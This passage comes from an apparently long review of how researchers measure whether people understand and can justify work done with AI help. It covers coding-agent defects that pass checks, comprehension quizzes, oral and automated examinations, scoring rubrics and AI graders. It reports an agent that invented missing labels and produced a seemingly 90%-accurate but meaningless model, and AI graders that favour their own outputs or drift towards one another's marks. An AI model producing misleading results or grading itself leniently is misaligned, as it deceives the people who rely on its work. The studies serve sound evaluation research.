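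Error recovery is a stricter measure than catching an error, because people have to notice that the AI is wrong and also find the right answer. People without AI solved only 24.6% of the visual puzzles, so many who suspected a mistake probably had no better answer to offer. An employee who says "B's total can't be right" without knowing the correct total has caught the error but has not recovered from it. A justification test should record both whether people catch an error and whether they recover from it.

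### Errors that pass the checks

People who supervise AI agents often look for signs of success, such as a program that runs, instead of reading the work itself. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when those signs are misleading. The researchers gave 36 people six short Python tasks and a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed an automatic check in two, and had a silent defect, an error that the check didn't detect, in the other two. The researchers had warned participants that the check covered only basic functions.

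One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A participant could expose this by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should give a balance of zero. Running the example supplied with the task might not reveal the error.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 attempts in which they failed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. The researchers used recordings of what participants did to trace how far each attempt got:

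| How far participants got | Attempts (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did more than run the required check | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without such a targeted check. Nearly everyone checked something, but in 23 attempts they made only a general check, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to look over its own code. In five attempts, they had the evidence but didn't see what it meant. These failures differ in what they reveal about a person's ability to justify the result. Someone who misreads a non-zero balance after a full refund doesn't understand what the program should do, while someone who never tried a refund might have understood if asked.

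The success rate also depended heavily on which error the researchers had planted, ranging from 8% on one task to 75% on the billing task. A score such as "found 39% of the errors" therefore means little on its own. Researchers can compare groups only if the groups search for the same errors or for errors that earlier participants found equally hard.

Participants who rated themselves as more skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. The study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so these percentages are rough. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, which suggests that practice delegating to an agent doesn't teach people to check its work.

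Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) found in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* that even experts often miss an agent's mistakes. They gave 20 professionals at a large technology company 30 minutes and an AI agent to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. The instructions pointed out that the data didn't record who had left. Left to itself, the agent typically invented this information from figures such as working hours, then "predicted" it from the same figures. The model then appeared more than 90% accurate, although it had predicted nothing about real departures.

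Fifteen people got as far as building a model, and 11 of the models had this flaw. None of the 11 people noticed. They included four of the six experts (67%) and seven of the nine novices (78%), a difference too small to be meaningful with so few people. The only two who recognised the danger were data scientists. Knowing the field may be necessary for catching such an error, but it is not enough. One expert handed the whole job to several agents and ran out of time before reviewing the result.

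Ma and colleagues then took the AI away and asked everyone to review a plan and a finished analysis on a related topic, which the researchers had planted with eight flaws. Participants often found mistakes they could recognise from the text alone. For example, 70% objected that the analysis left out employees who didn't use the software under study. But nobody noticed that the text described a correlation of −0.005, which is practically zero, as a real negative relationship. To notice this, they would have had to compare the statement with the number behind it, just as the employee would have to compare the assistant's totals with the quotes.

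This exercise doesn't test what people retained from their own work, because the flaws were in someone else's analysis. It would still be useful alongside a test that does. If people can't find a certain kind of error in anybody's work, their failure to find it in their own is weak evidence of how the AI affected their understanding.

### When the AI is rarely wrong

In most of these experiments, the AI was wrong far more often than current systems usually are. Half of the AI suggestions in Tao and colleagues' study were flawed, and they warn against treating their acceptance rates as estimates for ordinary use. Researchers choose such high error rates because they can measure error detection only when the AI makes an error, and a realistic study would contain very few errors.

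Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the difference that Tao and colleagues found, between accepting 65% and 41% of flawed suggestions. The number of flawed suggestions that each group must judge is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.65 × 0.35 + 0.41 × 0.59) / (0.65 − 0.41)² ≈ 64

Suppose each person judges eight suggestions. If half of all suggestions are flawed, 16 people per group are enough. If one in 50 is flawed, each group needs 400 people, who judge 3,200 suggestions in total. The real numbers would be higher, because judgements by the same person tend to be similar.

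Overall accuracy is almost useless as a measure when few suggestions are flawed. If one in 50 is, someone who accepts everything will be right 98% of the time. In Tao and colleagues' experiment, students who gave reasons rejected 14% of the sound suggestions. Students who judged equally well at this error rate would be right only about 85% of the time, so they would score lower than people who checked nothing.

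Reviewers also check less when errors are rare and miss a disproportionate share of them, according to earlier research cited by Naito (2026) in *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper on human review of AI output. *Looks Fine to Me* suggests this might happen quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. Just six people contributed to the second figure, and participants did no better overall after a visible failure than before one, so Dissanayake and colleagues rightly treat this result as suggestive.

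A higher miss rate doesn't necessarily mean that people have become less able to tell good advice from bad. When errors are rare, most suspicions turn out to be unfounded, so it makes sense to demand more evidence before rejecting anything. Suppose someone with a d′ of 1.3 wants to make as few mistakes as possible, counting missed errors and false alarms equally. Signal detection theory implies that they should set their threshold to catch about 74% of errors if half of all items are flawed, but only about 15% if one in ten is, even though their ability is the same in both cases. They should accept more false alarms than this when a missed error could kill a patient, but few people recalculate their threshold for each task.

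Planting more errors in the advice doesn't solve the problem by itself, because participants notice. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants saw the results of their first three tasks before doing three more, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. One said that failing a task had made them suspect "a trap in the questions". Practice may explain part of the improvement, but a person who expects traps behaves differently from an office worker whose assistant has been right for months. Researchers could instead recruit many people and plant only one error for each, after a series of sound answers.

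Errors in finished work are much easier to test at realistic rates of AI error, because the AI can be right throughout the task and researchers can insert as many mistakes as they need afterwards. Since the researchers tell people to look for mistakes, the test measures whether people can find errors when asked, not whether they would have looked unprompted. This matches the case where the manager shows the employee the memo and asks whether anything is wrong, but it can overstate how well the same employee would supervise the assistant on an ordinary day. Leaving some documents free of errors, and telling people in advance that some are, would also show how often people report mistakes that aren't there.

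## Questioning users about their own work

Researchers can write one set of questions about the box order because every participant gets the same three quotes. Most work with AI differs from person to person. Two programmers building the same website will write different functions, and two analysts reporting on the same market will use different sources. A fixed quiz can cover only what their work has in common, such as general programming knowledge, and a programmer may have that knowledge without knowing why their own program works. Oertel and colleagues avoided this problem by inserting errors by hand into every participant's code, which is slow.

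Another solution is to base each person's questions on the work they handed in. Programming teachers have taken this furthest, partly because computers can analyse code.

### Questions about Learners' Code

*Let's Ask Students About Their Programs, Automatically* (Lehtinen, Santos and Sorva, 2021) proposed a method called Questions about Learners' Code. Software reads a student's program to find facts such as which functions call themselves, then runs it to record facts such as a variable's value at a certain moment. It uses these facts to fill in question templates. A student who wrote a function to find the alphabetically first letter in a word might have to say which letter one of their variables holds the second time the function runs. The software already has the correct answer from running the program.

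Some templates are open-ended. In one, students justify the name they chose for a variable and say whether they have a better suggestion. This comes close to a justification test, but software in 2021 could not easily mark the answers.

The best-known results come from questions that researchers wrote by hand. Lehtinen, Lukkarinen and Haaranen (2021), in *Students Struggle to Explain Their Own Program Code*, studied an online course for working adults in Finland in autumn 2020, two years before ChatGPT. In one exercise, students wrote a function that joins a musical note and a pitch, so that "G" and 4 become "G4". After submitting it, they answered three questions: what the function's two inputs were called, where their values came from during testing, and how returning a value differs from printing it. About a third of the 82 students got at least one wrong. The share was slightly lower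 among the 68 students who answered questions about a second exercise, a rocket countdown.

These figures include some students whose programs didn't work. In the first exercise, 71 of the 82 students had a function that passed the automatic tests. Of those, 19 (27%) couldn't say where the values came from and 16 (23%) couldn't explain the difference between returning and printing, but only one couldn't name the inputs. Any answer earned the same few points, so some students may have been careless. Even so, a sizeable minority had working code they couldn't fully explain. Students can produce such code by guessing, copying or trying things until the tests pass. So if AI users can't explain their work, researchers need a control group to know how much of the problem comes from the AI.

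### A website built with a coding agent

Balepur and colleagues made such a comparison with 54 computer science students at two US colleges. The students had 50 minutes to build a website for a variant of tic-tac-toe in which players place two symbols per turn on a five-by-five board and win by filling a row or column. The researchers randomly assigned each student one of two tools, both running on GPT-4.1. One was an agent that edited the student's files directly and let the student accept or reject each change. The other was a chatbot that couldn't see the student's code and gave only general syntax help, in snippets of up to five lines. The researchers didn't tell the students that questions would follow.

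Afterwards, each student answered twelve questions about their own code, with no access to it apart from the snippets in the questions. GPT-5.2 wrote the wrong options for some questions and filled in templates for others. There were three questions of each of these kinds:

- **Names:** select the functions and other elements that appear in your code.
- **Own code:** choose which of two snippets that do the same thing is yours.
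- **Purpose:** choose what a snippet from your code is for.
- **Change:** choose what would happen to your website if a snippet were different.

The first two kinds test recall and the others test reasoning. A typical purpose question showed the function that draws the board and asked what it was mainly for. A change question might ask what would happen if the HTML gave the status message a new label while the rest of the code still looked for the old one. (The message would never update.)

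| Question | Agent users correct | Chatbot users correct | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 70% | 79% | 0.59 |
| Own code | 59% | 96% | 1.87 |
| Purpose | 63% | 86% | 0.83 |
| Change | 74% | 75% | 0.03 |

Across all twelve questions, agent users averaged about 67% and chatbot users about 84%, a difference of more than 0.8 standard deviations, which is large by the usual conventions. When agent users had to pick their own code from two snippets, they did little better than chance.

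That result is weak evidence of whether users can justify their code. Chatbot users had typed or adapted the code themselves, so they recognised it, much as people who write their own essays can quote them. The questions about purpose are more relevant to justification, because someone who doesn't know what a function is for can't explain why it is there. Agent users scored 23 percentage points lower on these questions, which is good evidence that they understood their code less well.

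The change questions resemble "What would change your mind?", since both ask about consequences, and agent users did about as well on them as the others. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that people who work with agents still understand how the website behaves. The first explanation is doubtful because both groups got a quarter of the questions wrong. Students may have worked out the answers from the snippets using general knowledge of web programming, which was similar in the two groups. The result is also too imprecise to show that agent users fully kept this ability, since the published averages give a 95% interval from a loss of about 18 points to a gain of about 16.

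The twelve questions tested knowledge that students would draw on to justify their work, but none asked why they had built something one way rather than another, or what was wrong with it.

Asking everyone different questions could also bias the comparison, because one group's questions may be harder. Agent users handed in JavaScript files averaging 125 lines, compared with 83 for the other group, so they had more to remember. Balepur and colleagues compared samples of questions from the two groups and found no clear difference in difficulty. They also found that the completeness of a student's website hardly predicted their score after controlling for background knowledge and the type of AI. These checks make it unlikely that harder questions explain the whole gap, although longer code may explain some of it.

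### Extending the code without the agent

The students then had 20 minutes to add three features to their own websites: a win for occupying all four corners, red and blue symbols, and a reset button. Everyone used the restricted chatbot because the researchers doubted they could enforce a ban on AI.

Agent users met about 4 percentage points more of the requirements, with a 95% interval from 16 points fewer to 24 more. But they had started with more complete websites because the agent had helped them with the first task. When Balepur and colleagues controlled for how complete the first version was, agent users did worse.

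A statistical model splits the 4-point difference into three parts:

6.5 + 17.7 − 20.4 ≈ 4

Agent users gained 17.7 points from having a better website to start with and lost 20.4 from understanding it less well. The remaining 6.5 points could easily be due to chance. On this account, the agent left students with better code but less ability to work on it, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

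That is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence from the questions. The researchers randomly assigned the tools, not the completeness of the first website or how well students understood it. A chatbot user who finished the whole website was probably an unusually good programmer, while an average student could finish it with the agent. Comparing students with equally complete websites therefore tends to compare average agent users with strong chatbot users. The background quiz corrects for some of this, but twelve multiple-choice questions can't measure all of someone's skill at building websites. The same problem arises when researchers score the reasons only of people who decided correctly.

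The extension task is still a useful addition because it shows how the loss of understanding affects students' work in practice. The study detected no harm to these students' performance over 20 minutes with some AI help still available. Students also preferred the agent, although they recognised that they understood their code less well.

### The live follow-up question

In an oral examination, the examiner can base each question on the last answer. If an employee says that supplier B was "the best value", a manager can ask what that means, then what would happen if the company needed the boxes within a week.

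Engelhardt (2026), in *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods*, describes a ten-minute version of this questioning for physics students who write simulations with AI. Students give an overview of their project, explain two or three parts of the code that the instructor picks, say what each plot means physically, and answer questions about why anyone should believe the results. The instructor might ask which plots would change if an object's mass doubled, or where in the program Newton's second law appears. If asked about the line that sets v to v plus a times dt, a student who understands it might say that it updates the velocity using Newton's second law, while one who doesn't might only read out the symbols.

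Before the examination, Engelhardt removes all comments from the code. Comments are plain-language notes explaining what the code does. AI systems write them fluently, so a student could sound knowledgeable by reading them aloud. Removing them serves the same purpose as withholding the assistant's comparison in the box order.

Engelhardt points out that students can still paste the stripped code into an AI the night before and rehearse its explanation. Live follow-ups are harder to rehearse because they depend on what the student has just said. Engelhardt adds that anyone who practises until they can handle such questions has learned the material anyway. That is a good reply for a teacher, but a researcher who wants to know what people retain from ordinary use of AI has a reason not to announce the examination.

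Engelhardt's standard questions for students include "What did the AI decide that you didn't?" and a follow-up about whether they overrode anything. An employee might answer that the assistant chose to compare prices and delivery times and to ignore the quality of the cardboard. This question uncovers alternatives that people never consciously rejected because the AI chose for them. But people can name only the choices they noticed. The business users described earlier all missed that the AI had kept each input within its past range, so they couldn't have mentioned it. The examiner therefore needs a separate list of the AI's decisions, perhaps from a session log, to see what is missing from the answer.

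There is little evidence on how well this format works. By July 2026, Engelhardt had used an informal version for one semester, in courses of three and five students, without removing comments. Other teachers report similar experiences in *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (Akbar, Challen and colleagues, 2026), an account of an online workshop for computing educators. One said that students who had done their own work answered within thirty seconds and knew where to look in their code, while others spent the full ten minutes searching for the answer to the first question. Participants also recommended asking students to change their work on the spot, because students can rehearse an explanation of what they handed in.

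Follow-up questions can also give the answer away. If a manager asks "Are you sure?" only after wrong answers, employees soon learn to change their answers when they hear it. Cho (2026) tries to avoid this in *Designing an AI Agent That Does Not Tutor* with an AI that questions physics students after both right and wrong answers. It repeats the student's own words and asks about a new case. When the first answer was right, the new case differs in exactly one respect and adds no other information. A student who then abandons the right answer probably understood it less well than the answer suggested.

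Keeping the AI neutral was hard. It praised correct answers or moved on from them faster, and giving it a list of forbidden phrases made it praise more. Cho tested the system only on simulated students, so real students may still take any follow-up as a sign that they were wrong.

### Automated examiners

Two universities have used AI to run whole examinations about students' own work. New York University's Stern School of Business built Viva after teachers noticed that many students couldn't explain a single decision in their well-written projects. *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (Ipeirotis and Rizakos, 2026) describes its use as a final examination. *Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026) describes the Autonomous Testing Center, which Bar-Ilan University in Israel built for an operating systems course.

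| | Viva | Autonomous Testing Center |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 36 in one term, 37 in the next | 247, in 546 sittings |
| Format | Spoken, 22 and 30 minutes on average | Typed, usually up to 16 minutes |
| Source of questions | A summary of the student's project, and a case from the course | Particular lines of the student's code |
| Who grades | Three AI models, which read one another's assessments before a final AI model sets the grade | One AI model for the answers and one for the code |
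| AI cost per examination | $0.29 and $0.96 for grading, plus a voice subscription at $99 a month | At most $1.37 |

Viva asks about a project's goals, data, methods and possible failures. It doesn't have access to the work itself, so it can't ask about a claim on a particular slide. In the Autonomous Testing Center, an AI proposes topics for each assignment, such as how the program handles errors, and staff remove the unsuitable ones. During the examination, another AI receives a few of these topics and the student's code and writes questions about specific lines. If an answer is good, the next question can be harder. The code stays on the screen, so students don't have to remember it.

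Some of the resulting questions are about alternatives. One student's program ran an empty function whenever a signal arrived and printed its messages elsewhere. The AI asked why the student hadn't printed them inside the function. The student gave practical reasons but missed the most important one, that printing there is unsafe, and scored 3 out of 5. An answer that says only what the code does also gets a 3, while a 5 requires explaining why the code does it.

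The Autonomous Testing Center allows students to use AI and grades their understanding of their code separately from whether they appear to have written it. One student's code looked strongly machine-generated, but the student explained it step by step and scored 92 on the oral part. Another scored 69 after failing to explain a command in their own script. A justification test should also grade the two separately, because an employee who let the assistant do all the work may still understand the result.

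The examination clearly measures something that code quality doesn't. On one exercise, 99.4% of students scored at least 90 on the automatic tests of their programs, while their oral scores ranged from 15 to 93. In the main analysis, Sarne and colleagues found that oral scores had practically no correlation with code quality (−0.07) but a moderate one with students' average grades across their degree (0.42). Good students may simply write better answers, so this is only indirect evidence that the examination measures understanding. Neither university has compared its automated grades with those of human examiners in a controlled study.

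A single examination is also a rough measure of one person. Students' oral scores on two different exercises correlated at only 0.31. Sarne and colleagues report a correlation of 0.34 in another course where staff gave two five-minute examinations, so human examiners may not do much better. Some of the variation must reflect real differences in how well students understood each program. Researchers can still use such scores to compare large groups, but an employer shouldn't judge someone by one conversation.

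Both systems made mistakes that a competent human examiner would probably have avoided. In its first term, Viva asked several questions at once in 31% of its turns. This fell to 11% after the developers added software to catch it. When students asked it to repeat a question, it reworded the question instead, and when they paused to think, it interrupted with "Are you there?" When told to pick one of eight cases at random, it picked the same one in six of seven examinations. Students also complained that its voice, cloned from a professor's conference speech, sounded aggressive.

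At Bar-Ilan, students filed 23 appeals and staff upheld 16 at least in part, including all five that contested the oral examination. The most widespread error was in the code grading, where the AI deducted points in 148 of 216 reviews on one exercise because of a fault in a file the teachers had supplied. An automated justification test could similarly blame employees for an error in a supplier's quote.

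### Anxiety, language, unequal questions and scale

Oral examinations may measure nerves as well as understanding. In the first term, 83% of the students who answered a survey about Viva found it more stressful than a written examination. In the second term, after the developers had fixed some of its faults, 63% did. But some students with anxiety-related accommodations said it was less stressful than a typical examination. An ungraded practice session and typed answers, which students can revise before sending, would probably help.

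Language is a related problem. One international student told Ipeirotis and Rizakos that the hard part was putting thoughts into English under pressure. The Autonomous Testing Center let students choose Hebrew or English and type their answers, but students still had to explain their work, which can be difficult in any language or format. Participants in the workshop that Akbar and colleagues describe had seen students fail to answer hypothetical questions about work they had done themselves, and couldn't always tell weak understanding from weak communication. Asking people to make a small change to their work lets them show understanding without much talking.

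Students also objected that Viva gave everyone different questions. Ipeirotis and Rizakos reply that only two students asked for a new grade and neither succeeded. This reply is weak because students rarely know how hard other people's questions were. The Autonomous Testing Center labels topics as easy, medium or hard and accounts for difficulty when grading, which is better, though an AI also assigns the labels. In an experiment, differences between individual questions will mostly average out across randomly assigned groups, but not if the AI changes the work itself, as the coding agent did by producing longer programs.

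The most common objection is that oral examinations take too long. Engelhardt needs two and a half hours to question 15 students for ten minutes each, and concedes that this won't work for a class of 300. The course with two five-minute examinations had 628 students, and 21 staff spent about 180 hours on the examinations. Automated examiners remove most of this work. A teaching assistant spent about 40 hours running the Autonomous Testing Center for a semester, whereas people would have needed an estimated 146 hours to conduct the same examinations. Instructors can also save time by questioning only some students each time, without announcing whom. For a single experiment with a few hundred participants, human examiners are expensive but feasible.

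### From the classroom to a workplace decision

Ipeirotis and Rizakos expect their approach to work in job interviews and professional certification, but they haven't tried it there. Much of it would transfer easily to the box order. A manager could give the employee the three quotes, withhold the assistant's comparison and ask:

- Why did you choose B over C?
- What did the assistant decide that you didn't?
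- If we needed the boxes within a week, whom would you choose?
- Show me how you would work out the total cost of each order.

The last question asks the employee to do something with the quotes, and may lead them to discover the missing shipping charge.

The answer key is harder to transfer, because software can find out what a program does by running it but can't check a purchasing decision that way. If an AI wrote the questions and answers from the assistant's comparison alone, it would assume B was cheaper than C and mark down an employee who had noticed the shipping charge. The AI would need the original quotes, and someone should check its answers against them. For decisions that rest on judgement, such as which candidate to hire, even the full documents may not be enough to determine what counts as a good reason.

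Employees also have more to lose than students. Someone who fears for their job is unlikely to admit accepting the assistant's figures without checking them, so employees will say honestly what the AI decided only where using AI is allowed and admitting it is safe. Researchers can promise confidentiality, which a manager usually can't.

Finally, researchers who study real workplace decisions will have to compare people whose decisions differ in difficulty. An employee who ordered boxes may get easier questions than one who chose an insurance policy. To estimate how much easier, researchers could give each set of questions to outsiders, as they would to measure how well people can score by guessing. Balepur and colleagues did something similar on a small scale. Two students who hadn't seen the code answered twelve of the recall questions and got 38% right, compared with the 50% expected from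 guessing, which is good evidence that people couldn't pick out the right options from the wording alone.

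## Turning answers into scores

Suppose two employees, Tom and Maria, both chose supplier B with an assistant's help. A researcher closes the assistant and asks each of them why. Tom writes:

> We needed the boxes within three weeks, so A wasn't realistic because it would have taken six. B offered the best balance of cost and lead time, since it could deliver in two weeks for less than C. C also had a high minimum order, and B's boxes are stronger.

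In fact, C has no minimum order and all three suppliers sell the same kind of box, so Tom's last two reasons are false.

### Checklist, overall impression or penalty

To use a checklist, the researcher lists the reasons a good answer should contain before reading any answers, and gives a point for each one that appears. For the box order, the list might be:

- The boxes have to arrive within three weeks.
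- A takes six weeks, which is too long.
- B would arrive in time.
- C would arrive in time too.
- B's quoted price is lower than C's.
- C's price includes delivery, and B's may not.

Tom earns four points. He loses one for not mentioning that C would be on time and one for overlooking delivery costs.

For a holistic rating, the researcher reads the whole answer and rates how well it justifies the choice, say from 1 to 5. Tom's answer is fluent and covers price, speed and quality, so a researcher who doesn't check it against the quotes might give it a 4.

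The researcher could also use the checklist but subtract a point for each false reason. Tom then has only two points.

Maria writes, "A takes six weeks and we need them in three. C's on time but dearer." She also earns four points on the checklist and loses none for false reasons. But her answer is so short that the same scorer might rate it a 3.

| Scoring method | Tom | Maria |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist (out of 6) | 4 | 4 |
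| Holistic rating (out of 5) | 4 | 3 |
| Checklist with penalty | 2 | 4 |

So Tom and Maria tie, Tom wins or Maria wins, depending on the method. Maria's answer is better for a test of justification, because a manager who believed Tom might rule out C next time because of a minimum order that doesn't exist. However, penalties for false reasons may lead cautious people to leave out true reasons they aren't sure of. Researchers can avoid choosing a penalty by reporting true and false reasons separately.

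Some mistakes are serious enough to outweigh everything else in an answer. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and AI systems grade open legal answers, describes a Polish study of an exam for judges in procurement disputes. An AI grader that had the examiners' criteria and the correct legal analysis gave three AI-written judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The examiners had given them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors. Researchers should therefore decide in advance which errors would make a justification fail, such as claiming that A could meet the deadline.

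They should also avoid penalizing the same mistake twice. Nagl explains that under German examination law, examiners may not deduct points again for reasoning that is wrong only because of an earlier mistake. Tom and Maria both missed the shipping charge and therefore thought B was cheaper than C. They each lose only one point for this, because the checklist has one point for comparing the quoted prices and another for noticing the difference in delivery costs.

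Checklists usually make scorers more consistent. In a German mock law exam that Nagl reviews, different graders' marks for the same script were 5.25 points apart on an 18-point scale without a points scheme and 2.94 apart with one. But overall impressions worked far better in another study, where practising attorneys judged AI-written answers that researchers had produced at three levels of quality. The attorneys' rankings correlated with the intended order at 0.91 when they picked the better of two answers and at 0.15 when they used rubrics. Nagl points out that the better answers in that study were better in every respect, which favours overall impressions. Tom's and Maria's answers have different strengths, and a researcher who only picks the better one doesn't record what either of them left out.

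### How far scorers agree

If two scorers often disagree about whether an answer contains a reason, the score depends on who marked it. The percentage of answers on which they agree can be misleading because they would sometimes agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two scorers read 100 answers and decide whether each one explains why A was ruled out. Each says yes to half of them. If they decided by tossing coins, they would both say yes 25% of the time and both say no 25% of the time, so they would agree on 50%. In fact they agree on 80%:

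κ = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6

If both scorers said yes to 90% of the answers, they would agree on 82% by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The same 80% agreement would then be slightly worse than chance, with a kappa of about −0.1. With more realistic data, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found that AI judges that agreed with people on 85% of comparisons had a kappa of only about 0.48.

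Studies covered in earlier sections report very different values:

| Study | What the scorers judged | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Stadler and colleagues | Which of seven points about sunscreen an answer contained | 0.92 |
| Goh and colleagues | Physicians' diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and next steps | 0.66 |
| Gallagher and colleagues | Four sections of a student's patient note, each from 1 to 4 | 0.40 |
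| Balepur and colleagues | Whether a website met each of 15 requirements (an AI judge and a human author) | 0.96 |

The 0.66 is a weighted kappa, which counts near misses as partial agreement. With weighting, Gallagher and colleagues' figure rises to 0.47, but it comes from only ten notes.

The highest value, from Balepur and colleagues, is the least related to justification. Their AI judge checked facts about code, such as whether a player could place a symbol on an occupied square, and not whether anyone had a good reason for writing the code that way. The researchers also tried five AI models and kept the one that agreed best with the author, which may have slightly inflated the figure.

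Scores can be more dependable than kappa suggests if several people mark each answer. Two of Goh and colleagues' graders marked every case independently, and discussed it if their scores differed by more than 10%. Averaging helps too. In a 1968 study that Nagl cites, 17 US law professors graded the same essays. The reliability of one professor's grades was 0.58, while that of the average of all 17 was 0.96. (Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that reflects differences between the essays.)

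Researchers should state whether the reliability they report is for one coder or for the average of several. Choi reports 0.87 for counterarguments and 0.82 for perspectives, both for the average of three coders. The equivalents for one coder are about 0.69 and 0.60, so scores from a later study with a single coder should be noisier.

### How noise shrinks a difference

Even if scorers agree perfectly, a test can measure people poorly because it has too few questions or because the questions test unrelated things. Internal consistency is the degree to which people who do well on one part of a test also do well on the others. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha. For a test with k parts,

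α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the parts' variances / variance of the total score)

If the parts are uncorrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the parts' variances, and alpha is 0. If the parts are perfectly correlated and have equal variances, alpha is 1.

Researchers often use alpha as an estimate of reliability. Goh and colleagues report 0.64 for their rubric. If that is the true reliability, 64% of the variance in scores reflects real differences between physicians' answers and the rest is noise. The noise makes scores more spread out, so a difference between groups looks smaller when researchers express it in standard deviations. A true difference of 0.5 becomes

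0.5 × √0.64 = 0.4

If noise in the scores shrinks a difference from 0.5 to 0.4 standard deviations, a study needs about 98 people per group instead of 63 to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The same noise can also make it too easy to claim that an AI does no harm. If researchers set the largest loss they will accept at 0.2 standard deviations of the noisy scores, they are allowing a loss of 0.25 standard deviations of the scores without noise. Noise doesn't shrink the average difference in points, which is a good reason to report points as well.

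Gallagher and colleagues found an alpha of 0.48 on one case and 0.25 on the other. With an alpha of 0.25, a true standardized difference of 0.5 would appear as 0.25. Gallagher and colleagues suggest that the time limit and students' inexperience may have contributed to the low alphas, but a study that used the same rubric with nearly 1,000 students at a more senior level reported an alpha of only 0.46.

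A good test can have a low alpha. For example, a test that covers both giving reasons and finding errors could have a low alpha because these are different abilities. Dropping one part would then raise alpha but make the test worse, so it would be better to report the parts separately. When Goh and colleagues left out the final diagnosis, alpha rose slightly, to 0.67, which suggests that scores for the final diagnosis correlated slightly less with the other scores than those did with one another.

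### AI graders

AI graders make it affordable to score thousands of open answers and to mark each one several times. They are also very consistent when given a model answer. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had six inexpensive AI configurations grade AI-written answers to Taiwanese exam questions. When the graders had the official answer, their reliability was 0.89, even without detailed marking criteria. Without the official answer, reliability fell to 0.63 and scores rose by 7% of full marks. Researchers should therefore give an AI grader the expected reasons instead of just asking it how good a justification is.

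Lin also had the AIs grade blank sheets and the official answers. The AIs gave every blank sheet zero and the official answers 99% on average. Researchers could run the same check before any justification test, although it would catch only gross failures.

Consistent AI graders don't necessarily agree with people. Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, found that automated scores for Estonian essays were about as good as human ones. But *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment* (2025) reports that five older models agreed poorly with expert markers of university essays. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026), agreement between people and an AI judge on 107 essays was only 0.46, where 1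 is perfect agreement. Part of the difficulty lies in the task, since *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) found that people also agreed less with one another on open-ended tasks.

AI graders can also influence one another. The three models that grade New York University's oral examinations gave identical marks on 29% of the criteria in the first term. This rose to 74% after they read one another's assessments, so only the first figure measures independent agreement. Ipeirotis and Rizakos think evidence led the models to change their marks, but can't rule out that they merely moved towards the others' scores. Before this exchange, Gemini's average was 16.3 out of 20 and Claude's was 13.0. A lenient grader does little harm in an experiment if it marks both groups, but it matters for a claim such as "80% of users could justify their decisions".

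The evidence on whether AI graders prefer long answers is mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost no relationship between length and the verdicts of 21 AI judges. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared answers with expanded versions and found that several models preferred the longer versions, while Claude tended to prefer the shorter ones. Researchers can test their own grader by adding sentences with no new information to some answers and checking whether the scores rise.

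Graders must also notice when the content changes. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked AI judges whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. The judges kept their verdict 94.5% of the time when only the wording changed, but they changed it only 31.9% of the time when the claim itself changed, for instance when a result from one river basin was extended to all basins. A similar test for the box order would change "A takes six weeks" to "A takes two weeks" in some answers. A grader that still gives the point is probably responding to the topic instead of the reason.

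The most serious risk for studies of AI assistance is that a model used as a grader may favour reasons it supplied itself. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 medical questions and then rank all eight answers to each question, with authorship hidden. On average, each model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other models did. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) similarly found that models preferred résumés they had written to equivalent résumés written by people.

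A checklist may not be enough to prevent this. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) found in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* that AI judges were too generous to their own outputs even on yes-or-no criteria that a computer program could check. On a medical benchmark, the bias was stronger for criteria that deducted points, so an AI grader might be especially lenient towards a false reason it had supplied. Lin, however, found no preference for answers from the same model family.

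These studies all concern text that the AI wrote. Someone who repeats an assistant's reasons from memory will usually change the wording, so the bias may well be weaker. Any remaining bias would raise the AI group's scores and hide a loss in users' ability to justify their decisions. Letting the assistant's model write the checklist could do the same, because the expected reasons would be the ones it had given its users.

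The simplest precaution is to use a grader from a different company than the assistant, as Balepur and colleagues did when they used Gemini to grade code written with GPT-4.1. Researchers should also have people score a sample of answers from each group without knowing which group each answer came from. If the AI grader gives higher scores than the human graders to the AI group but not to the control group, its scores are biased.

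### Could people guess the answers?

A multiple-choice question doesn't test what users know about their own work if the wording gives the answer away. Balepur and colleagues' recall questions ran this risk because the right options came from students' real code and an AI wrote the wrong ones, perhaps in a different style. The two outsiders who tried the questions did no better than chance, but such a small check could have missed a slight advantage.

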